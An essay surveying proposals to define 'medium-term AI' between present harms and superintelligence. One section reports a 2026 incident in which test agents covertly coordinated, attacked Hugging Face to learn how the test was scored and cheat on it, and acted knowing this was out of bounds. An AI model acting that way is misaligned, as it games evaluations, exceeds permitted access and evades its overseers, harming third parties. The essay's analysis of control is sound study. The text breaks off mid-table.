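# Medium-term AI: the attempt to define a middle ground between present harms and superintelligence

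## Two camps in the AI debate and the gap between them

Medium-term artificial intelligence is a category for AI, and its effects on society, that falls between the systems people already use or could soon build and machines with the general intelligence of a human. A few scholars proposed it in 2019 and 2020, and it is also called "mid-term", "mid-range" or "intermediate" AI. They thought that the people who study and argue about AI had split into two camps, one focused on harms already visible and the other on machines that might one day outthink everyone, and that hardly anyone was working on what lay between. One of the scholars, Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a US research organisation, also hoped both camps could agree that the middle period was important.

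Three terms recur in that dispute. Narrow AI does one kind of task, such as recognising faces or filtering spam, and cannot apply that skill to unrelated work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do the full range of intellectual work that people can do. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. When the dispute began in the mid-2010s, the systems in use were narrow, and AGI and superintelligence were hypothetical.

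### What each side holds

The names of the camps come from *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018), which appeared online in 2017. Presentists hold that "attention should go to existing and near-term AI", while futurists hold that it should go to "the potential for radically transformative long-term AI". Baum called the division a generalisation and noted that some experts accept both claims. The claims are compatible as worded and conflict only if attention is scarce, so that any money, conferences or officials' time that one side wins is lost to the other. Much of the bitterness came from people who believed this.

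Baum traces the futurists back to the early days of the field. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good warned of machines that would improve themselves until they far exceeded human intelligence, and other pioneers expected human-level machines soon. When these machines did not arrive, the field entered a slump known as an "AI winter". Most researchers turned to narrow systems, and many came to regard talk of thinking machines as bad for their reputations. Two developments later revived the subject. Deep learning, a method that trains many-layered networks on large amounts of data, began to work well enough to make both commercial products and grand predictions more believable. Then in 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a sober book about how a superintelligent machine might destroy humanity, which celebrities such as Elon Musk helped make famous. The presentist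 backlash followed within a couple of years.

Some futurists want to build AGI because they see it as the great scientific prize of their field. The rest argue from ethics that if every human life counts equally, then future lives count too, and there may be vastly more of them than there are people alive now. Certain kinds of AI could change the course of civilisation or end it, so even a small chance of such an event, decades or centuries away, deserves attention today. Baum gives no numbers, but invented ones can illustrate the reasoning. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a trillion future lives is an expected loss of a billion, and few present-day problems look large next to that. On this view, long-term AI competes for attention mainly with nuclear war and climate change, and hardly at all with near-term AI.

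Presentists, like most scientists and engineers, want to work on systems that exist. Claims about far-off machines are hard to test, which puts them outside normal science, and the field has already suffered from cycles of hype and disappointment. Presentists who care about social effects therefore focus on discrimination, military robots, the safety of self-driving cars or job losses. Governments and voters are receptive because they also tend to put near-term matters first.

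*Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* (Baum, 2020) reduces each camp's outlook to a few reasons. Presentists stress feasibility, certainty and urgency; futurists stress extreme capabilities and extreme consequences. Feasibility and certainty bear on whether anyone can do useful work on a problem now, while consequences bear on how much the problem matters. A presentist can therefore accept that superintelligence would be the most important event in history and still see no useful way to work on it now, and a futurist can accept that nobody knows when it will arrive without being any less worried. This partly explains why the two sides so often failed to address each other's arguments.

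### Mars, discrimination and the 25-year horizon

The best-known presentist line belongs to Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. In 2015, an interviewer asked him for the most valid reason to worry about destructive AI. He answered that he did not worry about it for the same reason that he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. Nobody had yet set foot on the planet, so "how can we productively worry about this problem now?" (quoted in Prunkl and Whittlestone, *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, 2020). Ng allowed that a computer might turn evil in some hundreds of years, but he objected that nobody could do anything sensible about it yet, though people often remember the joke as a claim about distance. In the fuller text of the interview, which Ciencia en Canoa's *Andrew Ng* (2015) reproduces, he adds that he does not know what will happen five years from now.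 Taken literally, that would rule out planning for most of the middle period as well as the distant one.

Ng did not take it literally himself. At a conference in San Francisco in March 2016, he repeated the Mars line, said he had no objection to committees on killer robots so long as he did not have to sit on one, and then turned to jobs. According to Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, he predicted that AI would replace some jobs "in the next couple of years" and said governments might need to pay people a basic income or, more realistically in the United States, pay them to study. In a written answer that HuffPost republished as *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat To Humanity*, he went further, arguing that fear of killer AI was already leading policymakers to spend resources on "a phantom". He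 named job displacement as the most notable of the problems AI would really cause. This argument states the scarcity premise openly, but it also makes an empirical claim about public spending, for which Ng gave no figures.

Kate Crawford, then a principal researcher at Microsoft, made the same charge more angrily, and based it on who gets hurt and who gets heard rather than on what engineers can foresee, as Ng had. In June 2016, in the New York Times' *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, she wrote that warnings from Musk and Bostrom had drawn millions of dollars and many conferences, and called the hand-wringing "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Her examples were sexism, racism and other discrimination built into the software that sorts people at work, online and in the courts. They included a tool for assessing criminals whose racial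 bias, as Baum retells the case, led to harsher sentences for African-Americans. In closing lines that Boing Boing excerpted, she wrote that the loudest voices on superintelligence were affluent white men, for whom a machine predator was perhaps the biggest threat left; for people who already faced bias, "the threats are here". That October, she and the legal scholar Ryan Calo argued in *There is a blind spot in AI research* (Crawford and Calo, 2016) that fears about the future were drawing researchers away from the risks of systems already in use.

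Baum gives the futurist answer to this, while conceding that it can seem harsh. A biased sentencing tool does grave harm to people now, but it may have little effect on the long-run future, whereas a transformative AI would have a large one. He finds it ironic that both positions rest on the principle that all people count equally. The answer depends on an uncertain claim about long-run effects, though. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices that current algorithms help to perpetuate could have lasting and even irreversible effects on inequality. If they could, then the problems Crawford raises matter on the futurists' own terms, whether or not she is right about distraction.

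The third exchange was ostensibly about dates. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, wanted to show that experts did not share Bostrom's fears. In March 2016 the professional society AAAI sent a one-question survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, people with long records of achievement in the field, asking when they thought "we will achieve Superintelligence". AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records 80 replies, a response rate of 41 per cent. Nobody expected superintelligence within 10 years, 7.5 per cent expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent expected it in more than 25 years, and the remaining 25 per cent thought it would never happen.

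Of the experts Etzioni cited, 92.5 per cent expected superintelligence to take more than 25 years or never arrive. He treated anything more than 25 years off as "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that November in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, published in MIT Technology Review. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years" in the survey, yet he was worried. The survey's conclusion was about danger, but it had asked only about timing. Bostrom had asked about danger in a poll of the hundred most cited AI researchers. By Dafoe and Russell's account, more than half of those who answered saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level machines would turn out badly for humanity, perhaps catastrophically.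 Bostrom had also written that his book's argument did not require a breakthrough to be close or its timing to be precisely predictable. Dafoe and Russell argued that if a catastrophe more than 25 years away deserves no attention, neither does the worst of climate change. They also noted that in September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed getting energy from atoms as "moonshine" less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard conceived of the chain reaction that would make it possible.

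They made the stronger case about the survey, but the Rutherford story is weaker than it looks. Events have proved eminent sceptics wrong, but they have also proved confident forecasters wrong, including several in early AI, and those forecasters are now forgotten. Etzioni replied briefly, partly to apologise for quoting an anonymous colleague who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He maintained that statements about AI risk should rest on data and left the details for time to settle. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important the risk is and how tractable, meaning how much anyone could usefully do about it in 2016, rather than about dates. The survey could not answer either question. Its longest category was also so wide that a fellow who expected superintelligence in 2042 ticked the same box as one who expected it in 2500, so the survey could not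 distinguish the decades between the foreseeable and the remote future.

### Offers of peace, and an empty middle

Baum began trying to reconcile the two camps while their dispute was at its height. In a short column, Baum (2016) proposed that both sides work on things that would help with near-term and long-term AI at once. His later paper developed this into a realignment, arguing that the division that ought to matter is between people who develop AI for its intellectual interest and people who develop it for the good of society. Presentists and futurists in the second group could work together on changing the norms of the profession, technical safety research and public policy. Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) called the split a mistake in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*. They argued that long-termists should care about policies, research directions and collaborations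 begun now because these could shape what happens much later, while researchers on current problems could use the long-termists' forecasting and contingency planning. Both proposals are sensible, but they connect the camps through work that serves both, and neither depends on anything important happening between the near and long term. Baum's proposal would also require more of the futurists, since he expected that it would often be useful to emphasise near-term AI, where researchers and officials were already interested.

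In July 2019 about 80 researchers, professionals and advanced students met in Edmonton, Canada, for a summer institute on AI and society, which a programme at the University of California, Los Angeles law school helped to run. In *Artificial Intelligence’s Societal Impacts, Governance, and Ethics*, which introduced the results, Parson, Fyshe and Lizotte (2019) described the attention that AI was getting as "bi-modal", with one peak at current problems such as bias and privacy and another at superintelligence. They found the "large middle ground" between the two disturbingly empty. In this middle ground, AI might transform societies while remaining mostly under human control. The effects they had in mind were large numbers of people losing their livelihoods, upheaval in the security relations between states, damage to democratic decision-making, extreme concentrations of wealth and power,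 and changes in what people can do and how they see themselves.

They attribute the gap to academic training. Scholars in disciplines that accept speculation, "often technical AI researchers and philosophers", focus on superintelligence, where the problems are elegant and reward pure reasoning. Scholars in most other disciplines distrust speculation and want arguments based on observable data, which come only from the present and the past, so they study current harms and historical precedents. The medium term suits neither group, because it is too tangled with economics, law and politics for a clean theoretical treatment and has not happened yet, so there is nothing to measure.

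Parson and colleagues admit to being "a little glib", and they did not count papers or survey departments. Their account fits philosophers well, and probably lawyers and social scientists, but it fits computer scientists less well. Ng and Etzioni were both technical AI researchers and firmly presentist, and Baum thought that most of their profession agreed with them. He says long-term AI struck them as speculative and untestable, the same aversion that Parson and colleagues find in the other disciplines. A preference for evidence may well have kept people out of the middle ground, but it seems to have influenced engineers as well.

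## The UCLA definition: wider use, still under human control

Parson had begun to map this middle ground before the Edmonton meeting. He and three colleagues at the law school of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) worked on a project called AI PULSE, which held a workshop entitled "AI in Strategic Context" in May 2018. They published seven of the workshop's papers the following February. In the introduction, *Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context*, Parson, Re and colleagues (2019) gave the first explicit definition of medium-term AI, which they called the middle or intermediate range.

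They wanted questions that few others were studying and where their experience in energy, environmental, internet and cybersecurity policy would be useful. They thought current harms and existential threats were no less important, but plenty of excellent work on those was already under way. The definition therefore sets the scope of a research programme, and they call its edges "a bit diffuse".

### Where the middle begins

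Parson and colleagues asked who makes the decisions in which AI plays a part, rather than starting with what machines can do. The AI of 2019 fitted into decisions that an identifiable person or organisation was already making. Firms put it into products they sold to known customers. Doctors, pharmacists and stockbrokers could use it for advice, and some of them might lose work to it. Courts and company boards, which people treat more or less as single decision-makers, could use it in the same way. Parson and colleagues called this pattern "a social and historical contingency". Firms had built what they could quickly sell to the world as it was, but the technology itself did not have to stay within those limits.

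The middle range begins when AI works on a greater scale than this, with changes in scope, complexity and integration. The paper doesn't define these words. Scale seems to mean how many people and transactions a system handles, scope how many kinds of business it deals with, and integration how far formerly separate systems act as one. The paper describes three ways AI could enter this range.

Medium-term AI could change the nature of a familiar job by doing it on a much larger scale. Suppose one bank uses software to score loan applicants. The bank still decides whom to lend to, and a rejected applicant can try another bank. If a single system scored everyone in the country for loans, tenancies and jobs, banks, landlords and employers would have little left to decide, and a rejected applicant would have nowhere else to go. The example is invented, but it fits the effects Parson and colleagues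 describe, in which existing decision-makers lose power or their aims and dealings with one another are transformed.

AI could also bring under control outcomes that nobody now decides, such as prices, social norms and the balance of power between states, which emerge from the actions of many people and institutions. *Could AI Drive Transformative Social Progress?* (Parson, Lempert and colleagues, 2019), a later paper from the same circle, describes an imagined version of ride-hailing. AI agents acting for groups of drivers bargain with the companies and with the passengers' own agents, and the system settles terms that share the gains fairly. The drivers' share now depends largely on the market power of one or two companies, whereas in the imagined system somebody would have to specify what a fair share is.

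Finally, AI might do things that nobody does at present, alone or through institutions, perhaps because nobody can imagine them. This part of the definition has no examples. It is a fair warning against assuming that the future will be a larger version of the present, but it is hard to use as a criterion because nobody can check whether a proposed system belongs to a class that people cannot imagine.

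The definition divides up the subject as a lawyer would. Legal rules mostly assign duties to somebody who makes a recognised kind of decision, as when a doctor owes care to a patient or a company answers for its products. If AI takes the decision away from that person, or creates a decision where there was none before, the existing rule may not apply to anyone. That is presumably why Parson and colleagues expected even "the meaning of governance" to change.

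### Where it ends, and what lies in between

The UCLA definition uses human control to set the upper limit of the middle range. AI within the range is "not self-directed or independently volitional", and people still control, to a substantial degree, how it is developed and used. Beyond the range lie existential risks and the "singularity", a hypothetical point after which AI controls its own further progress. The UCLA group concedes that it may be unclear how much control people really have in a particular application, and that the details matter a lot. The condition supports the group's main point, that AI needs no will of its own to transform a society.

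Their examples vary widely. AI might coordinate production and trade on a larger scale than any company does. It might take over some of the work of legislatures, agencies, courts or elections, as it already had in small ways. It might disrupt competition, in business and elsewhere, and so shift power among individuals, companies and public bodies. It might also give people new ways to influence one another. The harmful examples are the targeted political messages of 2016 and after, and the danger of a more durable totalitarianism, but they also mention AI that encourages healthier living, AI psychotherapy and new religions (the first church centred on AI had already opened). Lastly, AI might unsettle how people see themselves, for instance by filling public life with convincing fakes until citizens no longer share the beliefs on which democracy and markets depend.

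They do not assume that the effects will be bad on balance. Firms generally develop products that people want, and customers buy them voluntarily, so the first effects of AI should be mainly beneficial. This is the best reason for being relaxed about AI, but it weakens as systems reach the larger scale that defines the middle range. As a system grows, it affects people who took no part in the sale, and its use in a court or an election does not involve a sale to the people affected. A firm that notices the wider damage will often lack the knowledge and authority to repair it.

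### Why the middle might matter most, and how to study it

In their abstract, Parson and colleagues suggest that mid-term effects "may be of greatest importance" because disruption is probable, it could be large and people can influence it by preparing. One way to read this is that the value of working on a problem is the product of how likely the problem is, how much harm it would do and how much difference the work would make, so a very low figure for any of these pulls down the total. Bias in present systems is certain but, on this view, disrupts society less. Superintelligence would have vast effects but is uncertain and hard to prepare for. Mid-term effects rate fairly high on all three factors. However, Parson and colleagues give no figures, and a futurist could answer that the stakes of superintelligence are large enough to outweigh its low scores elsewhere, so "may be" is about as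 strong a claim as their argument supports.

Parson and colleagues also raise a difficulty for their claim that people can influence the outcome. The Collingridge dilemma, named after the technology scholar David Collingridge, is that a technology is easiest to steer before its effects are known and hard to steer afterward, because by then many people have a stake in it. Preparing for mid-range AI means acting when knowledge is scarcest. They regard the dilemma as a real tension but not an absolute bar, so much depends on whether anyone can learn something useful early.

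Mid-range AI cannot be studied in the usual ways. It has left no record to observe, and it is not powerful enough for analysts to reason about it as people do about superintelligence, by assuming what a machine can do and deducing the consequences without considering the companies, voters and governments around it. Parson later gave the same explanation for why the middle had been neglected.

Their remedy is to study those companies, voters and governments. The analyst asks who decides to develop, train, test and deploy a system, what they want, what they know and can do, and how they will respond to one another. This has an advantage over studying particular algorithms, because interests and rivalries often last longer. Even a quick look at the developers of 2019 showed motives other than profit. Several leading firms were so rich and secure that they could pay for research far from any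 product. They also needed scarce and sometimes eccentric talented people, who brought scientific curiosity and a wish to show off technical skill. The Chinese government, which had its own aims at home and abroad, influenced leading Chinese firms to varying degrees, and one major developer was a non-profit. Parson and colleagues add politicians, people seeking fame and people with malicious aims, so harm can be deliberate as well as accidental.

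This is a sensible place to start, but a list of motives does not show which will prevail. The workshop papers were an early attempt to go further. One applies game theory to autonomous weapons. Others examine trade secrecy and bias in systems that learn from a single example, the lessons of the political fight over genetically modified organisms, voluntary standards as a stopgap for regulation, algorithms as political objects, and friction between regions with different technical cultures. *Bezos World or Levelers* (Lempert, 2019) asks how AI might make fundamentally different future worlds possible, and contrasts one that restricts human agency with one that strengthens it. That essay is plainly about the middle range, but bias and weak regulation were already current topics, and Parson and colleagues acknowledge how hard it was to direct attention beyond immediate concerns.

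### From a navigation app to a city's traffic

The fullest example came from the 2019 Summer Institute in Edmonton, where one of eight working groups spent a day and a half on turn-by-turn navigation. Parson and colleagues summarise the group's discussions in their introduction to the results. A navigation app looks for the fastest route for one driver to one destination, with a few options such as avoiding freeways. This is ordinary near-term AI, a product that helps a person with a decision they were already making.

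Then many drivers began to follow the same advice, and traffic increased on residential side streets. Traffic planners knew this problem well, but nobody had connected it with navigation apps until the shortcuts filled up. No driver had decided to send so many cars past those houses, and the apps were only minimising each driver's journey time.

The group then considered what would happen if the separate apps grew into a single system that ran a whole city's traffic signals and coordinated its private and public vehicles, both human-driven and driverless. Such a system would affect the character of neighbourhoods and the safety of everyone using the streets. It would also determine who gets priority. Cities now handle priority crudely, by giving ambulances right of way and reserving some lanes for shared cars or drivers who pay a toll, but an integrated system could rank every type of user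 on every street. The system would even affect police work and public finance, because some local governments depend on traffic fines and would lose that income if every vehicle were kept within the rules.

A city now settles these matters through a mixture of planning, custom and accident, and does not have to state how many minutes of commuters' time a quiet street is worth. A system that optimises traffic needs some such figure, and if its designers leave quiet out of the calculation, quiet will in effect have a value of zero. The designers therefore set, knowingly or not, an outcome that used to emerge from thousands of separate journeys.

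More broadly, Parson and colleagues argue that institutions often serve purposes that appear nowhere in their official missions. Armed forces exist for defence, for example, but have also long offered young people from disadvantaged backgrounds training and upward mobility. Software built to serve only the official mission can damage these other purposes without anyone having chosen to give them up. Writing them into the software is not an easy fix, since they are often vague and contested, and some may survive only because nobody has had to spell them out.

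The group started from navigation apps and went on to consider a whole city's traffic, but in its short time it produced only a variation on a product already on the market. Millar (2019), *Mob.ly App Makes Driving Safer by Changing How Drivers Navigate*, is a mock press release for an imaginary app that looks for the least mentally demanding route. The app would steer new drivers, elderly people and parents of young children away from unprotected left turns, major highways and confusing junctions. The piece makes the useful point that speed is only one of the values a designer could choose. But Mob.ly would serve one driver at a time, which leaves it in the near term.

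### Scale without a threshold

In *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*, Baum objected to the UCLA definition on the grounds that near-term AI is arguably already in use on a large scale, and that there may be no clear line between its scale and that of mid-term AI. The navigation example supports his objection, because the traffic on the side streets was a collective effect that no individual had chosen, and it came from apps that people already had on their phones. Several of the other examples raise the same problem. Parson and colleagues themselves said that political targeting and automated government decisions had already begun, and that the mechanisms by which AI displaces livelihoods were already operating.

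Parson and colleagues require scale that changes an activity in kind, which is more than a large number of users, but this leaves open how to recognise such a change. The city traffic system suggests a workable test, which is whether AI has turned a by-product into a decision. With separate apps, the amount of traffic on a side street was a by-product. In the integrated system, somebody has to set it, directly or through the software's goals, so a regulator can ask who that is and on whose behalf they act. This test would exclude some cases that Parson and colleagues wanted to include. Fake videos, for instance, may weaken shared beliefs without giving anyone control over them. Their looser criterion includes such cases but makes the category's boundary less clear.

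Baum presented his objections as quibbles and called the definition reasonable, especially for studying impacts and governance.

### Control, and the break-in at Hugging Face

Baum also objects to the definition's upper boundary. Long-term AI might escape human control, but it need not, and some of the writing about it, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, is about how to keep it under control. If that effort succeeded, a superintelligent machine that did as people told it would, on a strict reading of the UCLA definition, count as mid-range AI, in the same class as a city traffic system.

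The requirement of human control also changes from one paper to the next. In February 2019 mid-range AI was under human control "to a substantial degree", and in the Summer Institute introduction it was "mostly" under human control. In their paper on social progress, Parson and colleagues say only "at least formally", which is a much weaker requirement, since a minister who signs whatever the software recommends has formal control. In the same paper they imagine AI systems, "perhaps self-owned or self-controlled", running factories, housing or public transport, and it is hard to see how those would meet even the weakest version.

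Another group in Edmonton tried to define "meaningful human control" in weapons, aviation and medicine. It soon decided it first had to ask why such control is desirable. Human control can help a system cope with unfamiliar conditions, and it keeps someone legally and morally accountable, but it can also slow the system down and introduce human error. The group thought the best balance probably differed a lot among the three fields.

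An incident in July 2026 illustrates the problem. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software and launched tens of thousands of agents, meaning AI models that carry out long tasks by taking actions on a computer. It intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which three researchers prepared over six days at OpenAI's premises. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of these went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat on it. Many had been stuck on tasks that were unintentionally impossible. Their instructions permitted only one way of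 solving each task, and they acknowledged in their recorded reasoning that the attack was out of bounds.

These systems were arguably still under human control. People had trained them, set their tasks and chosen to run them with reduced safeguards, and the goal of passing the test came from people. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the monitoring OpenAI had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running then. When a security alert finally came on 19 July, staff investigated and began to shut the tests down. On this reading, OpenAI could have controlled the systems but failed to use the means it had.

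During the attack, however, nobody at OpenAI was in control in practice. One of its teams had noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp their significance. Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July, six days before OpenAI's alert. In the meantime, agents had been giving one another assignments. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. One hesitated because the action looked unauthorised, then went ahead when another agent gave it the signal. A few others refused to take part. OpenAI concluded that AI agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed".

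METR's researchers did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, and they relied heavily on AI, including one of the models involved in the attack, to read the enormous record, so some details may turn out to be wrong. Their broad account still agrees with OpenAI's. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that observers regarded the break-in as the first real-world case of a loss of control over AI, although its immediate consequences were limited.

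The incident is hard to fit into the UCLA definition because Parson and colleagues contrast self-directed AI with AI that people develop and deploy, as if a system had to be one or the other. These agents were both, since people built and launched them for a purpose, but the agents chose their own methods and targets for several days. "Under human control" can mean that people set the goal, choose the means or are able to intervene in time. The distinction rarely matters for a navigation app, but when agents work for days without supervision, people may set the goal without choosing the means or being able to intervene in time.

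Baum pointed out that highly capable AI might remain under control. In the break-in, by contrast, people lost control of AI without anything resembling a singularity. Capability and control can therefore vary separately, and a loss of control is a poor sign that the middle range has ended. The actor-centred method works better for this incident, provided that the AI agents are added to the list of actors. OpenAI's interest in measuring what its models could do helps to explain why it reduced the safeguards. To explain the attack, an analyst also has to examine the agents' goals, abilities and influence on one another.

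## What "medium" measures: years, feasibility, capability or impact

Parson and colleagues defined the medium term by scale and human control because they were interested in governance. Baum's *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* treats this as one choice among several. People often call AI near-term or long-term without making clear what they mean, and Baum lists six measures they might be using.

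### Six scales and a mixed definition

The medium term falls somewhere in the middle of each of six scales. The simplest is the calendar, on which the near term runs from year A to year B, the medium term from B to C and the long term from C to D. Feasibility runs from what engineers can already build to what would be hardest to achieve. Certainty, which is closely related, runs from AI that people clearly can build to AI that remains speculative. Capability runs from the least to the most able systems, and impact, which Baum links to capability, runs from the mildest effects on society to the most extreme. Urgency runs from the most pressing problems to the least, though Baum says only that the near term is "arguably" the most urgent.

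Measuring impact also requires deciding which people and periods to count. Baum compares the effect of near-term AI on near-term society with the effect of medium-term AI on medium-term society, and so on, and supposes that each is larger than the last. Someone who thinks that only people alive today matter morally, or who discounts future effects as economists often do, may instead conclude that near-term AI has the largest impact. Someone who expects effects to last could add up everything that near-term AI does in the near, medium and long terms, which would raise its total. Baum sees merit in these alternatives but keeps to the simple comparison.

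He based his own definition on the dispute between presentists and futurists, taking feasibility from the presentists and capability from the futurists. He defined near-term AI as AI that already exists or has a clear path to being built and deployed without a major research breakthrough. Long-term AI has at least human-level general intelligence. Medium-term AI is everything else, meaning AI that still needs a breakthrough but falls short of human-level general intelligence.

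Baum considered a broader definition of the long term that would include any AI with large, transformative effects. This would have included narrow systems that put huge numbers of people out of work, which some scholars class as a long-term problem. But "large" and "transformative" are vague, and Baum thought the AI of 2020 arguably qualified already. He concedes that the terms he chose instead, "clear" and "major", are also vague, and that a programmer and a policymaker might reasonably draw the line in different places.

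The definition also has a gap that better wording would not fix. It sorts AI by whether there is a clear path to building it and whether it reaches human level, which gives four combinations, but Baum names only three. The fourth is human-level AI that developers can already see how to build, which would be near-term by feasibility and long-term by capability. If AGI turned out to need only more money and computing power, the medium term would no longer lie between the near and long term. The definition therefore works only if AGI needs at least one more breakthrough, which was a reasonable forecast in 2020.

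### A bomber in the 2050s

Baum admits that using one scale for the near term and another for the long term blurs the chronology in two ways. One is that AI that is practical today may remain in use for decades, especially as a component of something larger, such as military equipment. A 2016 US government report found that some American nuclear weapon systems still used 8-inch floppy disks of 1970s design. The B-52H bomber dates from the 1960s, and the United States plans to keep flying it through the 2050s. Baum imagines someone fitting it with current algorithms and leaving them there. Thirty years later, that software would still be near-term AI by his definition, despite being past the 25 years that Etzioni treated as the foreseeable horizon.

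AGI, on the other hand, might arrive soon. Baum plots the median answers from four surveys that asked AI researchers when they expected human-level or superhuman machines. The answers spread over many decades, and some of the earlier ones fall within 25 years. He does not rely heavily on them because only one survey published its full data, earlier predictions about AI had often been unreliable, and he suspects that nobody is an expert on this question. Still, his definition allows long-term AI to arrive while old near-term AI remains in use, so an AGI could exist in the 2040s alongside a bomber running software from 2020.

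Part of the confusion comes from the word "term", which can mean a kind of AI or a stretch of time. Baum defines kinds of AI, but his medium-term AI hypothesis, that some intermediate period matters to both camps, needs a stretch of time. One way to turn the kinds into periods is to date each kind from when it is first built. The medium term then begins when somebody builds AI that had no clear path in 2020, and ends when somebody builds AGI. This resolves the bomber example, since it no longer matters how long old software stays in use. The length of the period is still unknown. It might be a century or a few years, and there will be no medium term if the first real breakthrough leads straight to AGI.

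### Five to ten years, or five to fifteen

Counting in years avoids this uncertainty. Prunkl and Whittlestone give as an example of medium-term impacts what different sectors might look like in 5 to 10 years as a result of current trends in AI. Jess Whittlestone and Shahar Avin, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, look ahead 5 to 15 years in *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’*. The web version, published by the university's Trust & Technology Initiative, has no byline or date, but the initiative's collection *Digital Future(s)* (2020) includes the same essay and credits it to them. Whittlestone therefore co-wrote both definitions within about a year, yet their upper limits differ by five years. Neither text explains its figures, so they are probably only rough indications.

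Whittlestone and Avin want a middle ground because they see problems with both ends. Work on near-term problems, they argue, is bound to be somewhat reactive. Bias and privacy became widely recognised as serious problems only after well-publicised failures, such as racial bias in algorithms that rate prisoners for parole, and data breaches when the AI company DeepMind worked with the Royal Free Hospital in Britain. As AI spreads into more important areas, mistakes will do more harm and be harder to repair. Human-level AI, on the other hand, is so abstract that worrying about it doesn't help anyone decide what to do today.

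They recognise this as the Collingridge dilemma, so they look for a "sweet spot" between 5 and 15 years away. Effects in that range follow closely enough from current research for people to prepare, but are far enough away that they are not yet entrenched.

Whether there is such a spot depends on how quickly foresight fades. Suppose the value of preparing for an effect is the product of how well people can foresee it and how free they still are to change it. If foresight falls steadily from perfect to nothing over 20 years, while freedom rises steadily from nothing to complete, the product peaks at ten years, the middle of Whittlestone and Avin's range, at 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. But if foresight fell quickly at first, to about 40 per cent after four years, the peak could come then, at about 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.08. These numbers are invented, but they show that the dilemma alone does not guarantee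 that the best moment is 5 to 15 years away, and that preparing may have little value even at the best moment.

Technologies also become entrenched at different speeds. A city may keep its traffic signals for decades, whereas an app can spread within months, so a single range of years is unlikely to suit both. Whittlestone and Avin want AI researchers to work at length with the many kinds of people the technology would affect, rather than simply extend current trends, because intuition is a poor guide to how future systems will behave. They say existing methods favour either deep expertise or wide participation, and none is ideal for combining the two. The sweet spot therefore depends partly on the hope that foresight can improve.

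### Separating capabilities from impacts

Prunkl and Whittlestone's more basic complaint about sorting AI by "terms" was that definitions often change scale halfway through. A 2017 career guide by Miles Brundage, for example, described near-term issues as those society is "grappling with today", and long-term issues as those that arise, or become much worse, when AI is much more advanced. This defines the near term by date but the long term by how far the technology has progressed. A few months after their paper, Baum, who cites it, published a definition that also changes scale, though he did so openly and for a reason.

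In "Beyond Near- and Long-Term", Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone propose four dimensions to replace the distinction between near-term and long-term research. *Capabilities* is whether research concerns current systems or much more advanced ones, and *impacts* is whether it concerns immediate effects on society or effects in the far future. *Certainty* ranges from well-understood problems to speculative ones. *Extremity* is whether research covers effects of every size or gives priority to very large ones. All four are matters of degree. Capabilities and impacts are two things that "near-term" might mean, while certainty and extremity are better understood as reasons for choosing one problem over another.

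Prunkl and Whittlestone use some of the same terms as Baum but with different meanings. When Baum ranks AI by impact, he means the size of its effects, which Prunkl and Whittlestone call extremity. They use "impacts" for how far off the effects are. Baum uses "certainty" for whether people can build the AI, while Prunkl and Whittlestone use it for how well people understand its consequences.

Prunkl and Whittlestone argue mainly that researchers who don't distinguish capabilities from impacts will overlook the long-term effects of present systems. Even without any advance in AI, today's algorithms might make inequality permanent, and applications that depend on personal data might gradually change what people expect of privacy. Prunkl and Whittlestone plot capabilities on the horizontal axis of a chart and impacts on the vertical. They put the AI Now Institute, a New York group that studies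 the social effects of AI, in the bottom left corner, which represents current systems and immediate effects. Most of their own work belongs in the upper left, which represents longer-term effects of current or moderately improved systems. They chose that work mainly because others had neglected it.

Baum's way of counting impact leaves out the effects of near-term AI on long-term society. He pairs the AI of each period with the society of the same period, so he covers only the chart's diagonal from bottom left to top right. He knew this, since he also considered adding up lasting effects, but his choice excludes some of the best reasons a futurist could have for caring about present algorithms.

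Prunkl and Whittlestone still call for research on medium-term impacts and on the advances that might come well before AGI, and they suspect that the two-way split caused people to neglect both. They describe their own subject as the medium-to-long-term impacts of near-to-medium-term capabilities. The phrase is long, but it makes clearer what they study than "medium-term AI" would. The drawback of sliding scales is that they have no boundaries, and that placing a problem on them may mean first settling a disputed question, such as whether AI could do lasting damage to democracy. Prunkl and Whittlestone think that arguing about such questions would be useful in itself.

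### Four awkward cases

The table below applies Baum's six scales from the standpoint of 2020. The placings are judgements, and some of them are open to argument.

| Scale | Biased sentencing software | Bomber running 2020 AI in the 2050s | Lasting inequality caused by present algorithms | AGI built within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | Near | Long | Near for the software, long for the effect | Medium |
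| Feasibility | Near | Near | Near | Medium |
| Certainty | Near | Near | Near for the software, long for the effect | Long |
| Capability | Near | Near | Near | Long |
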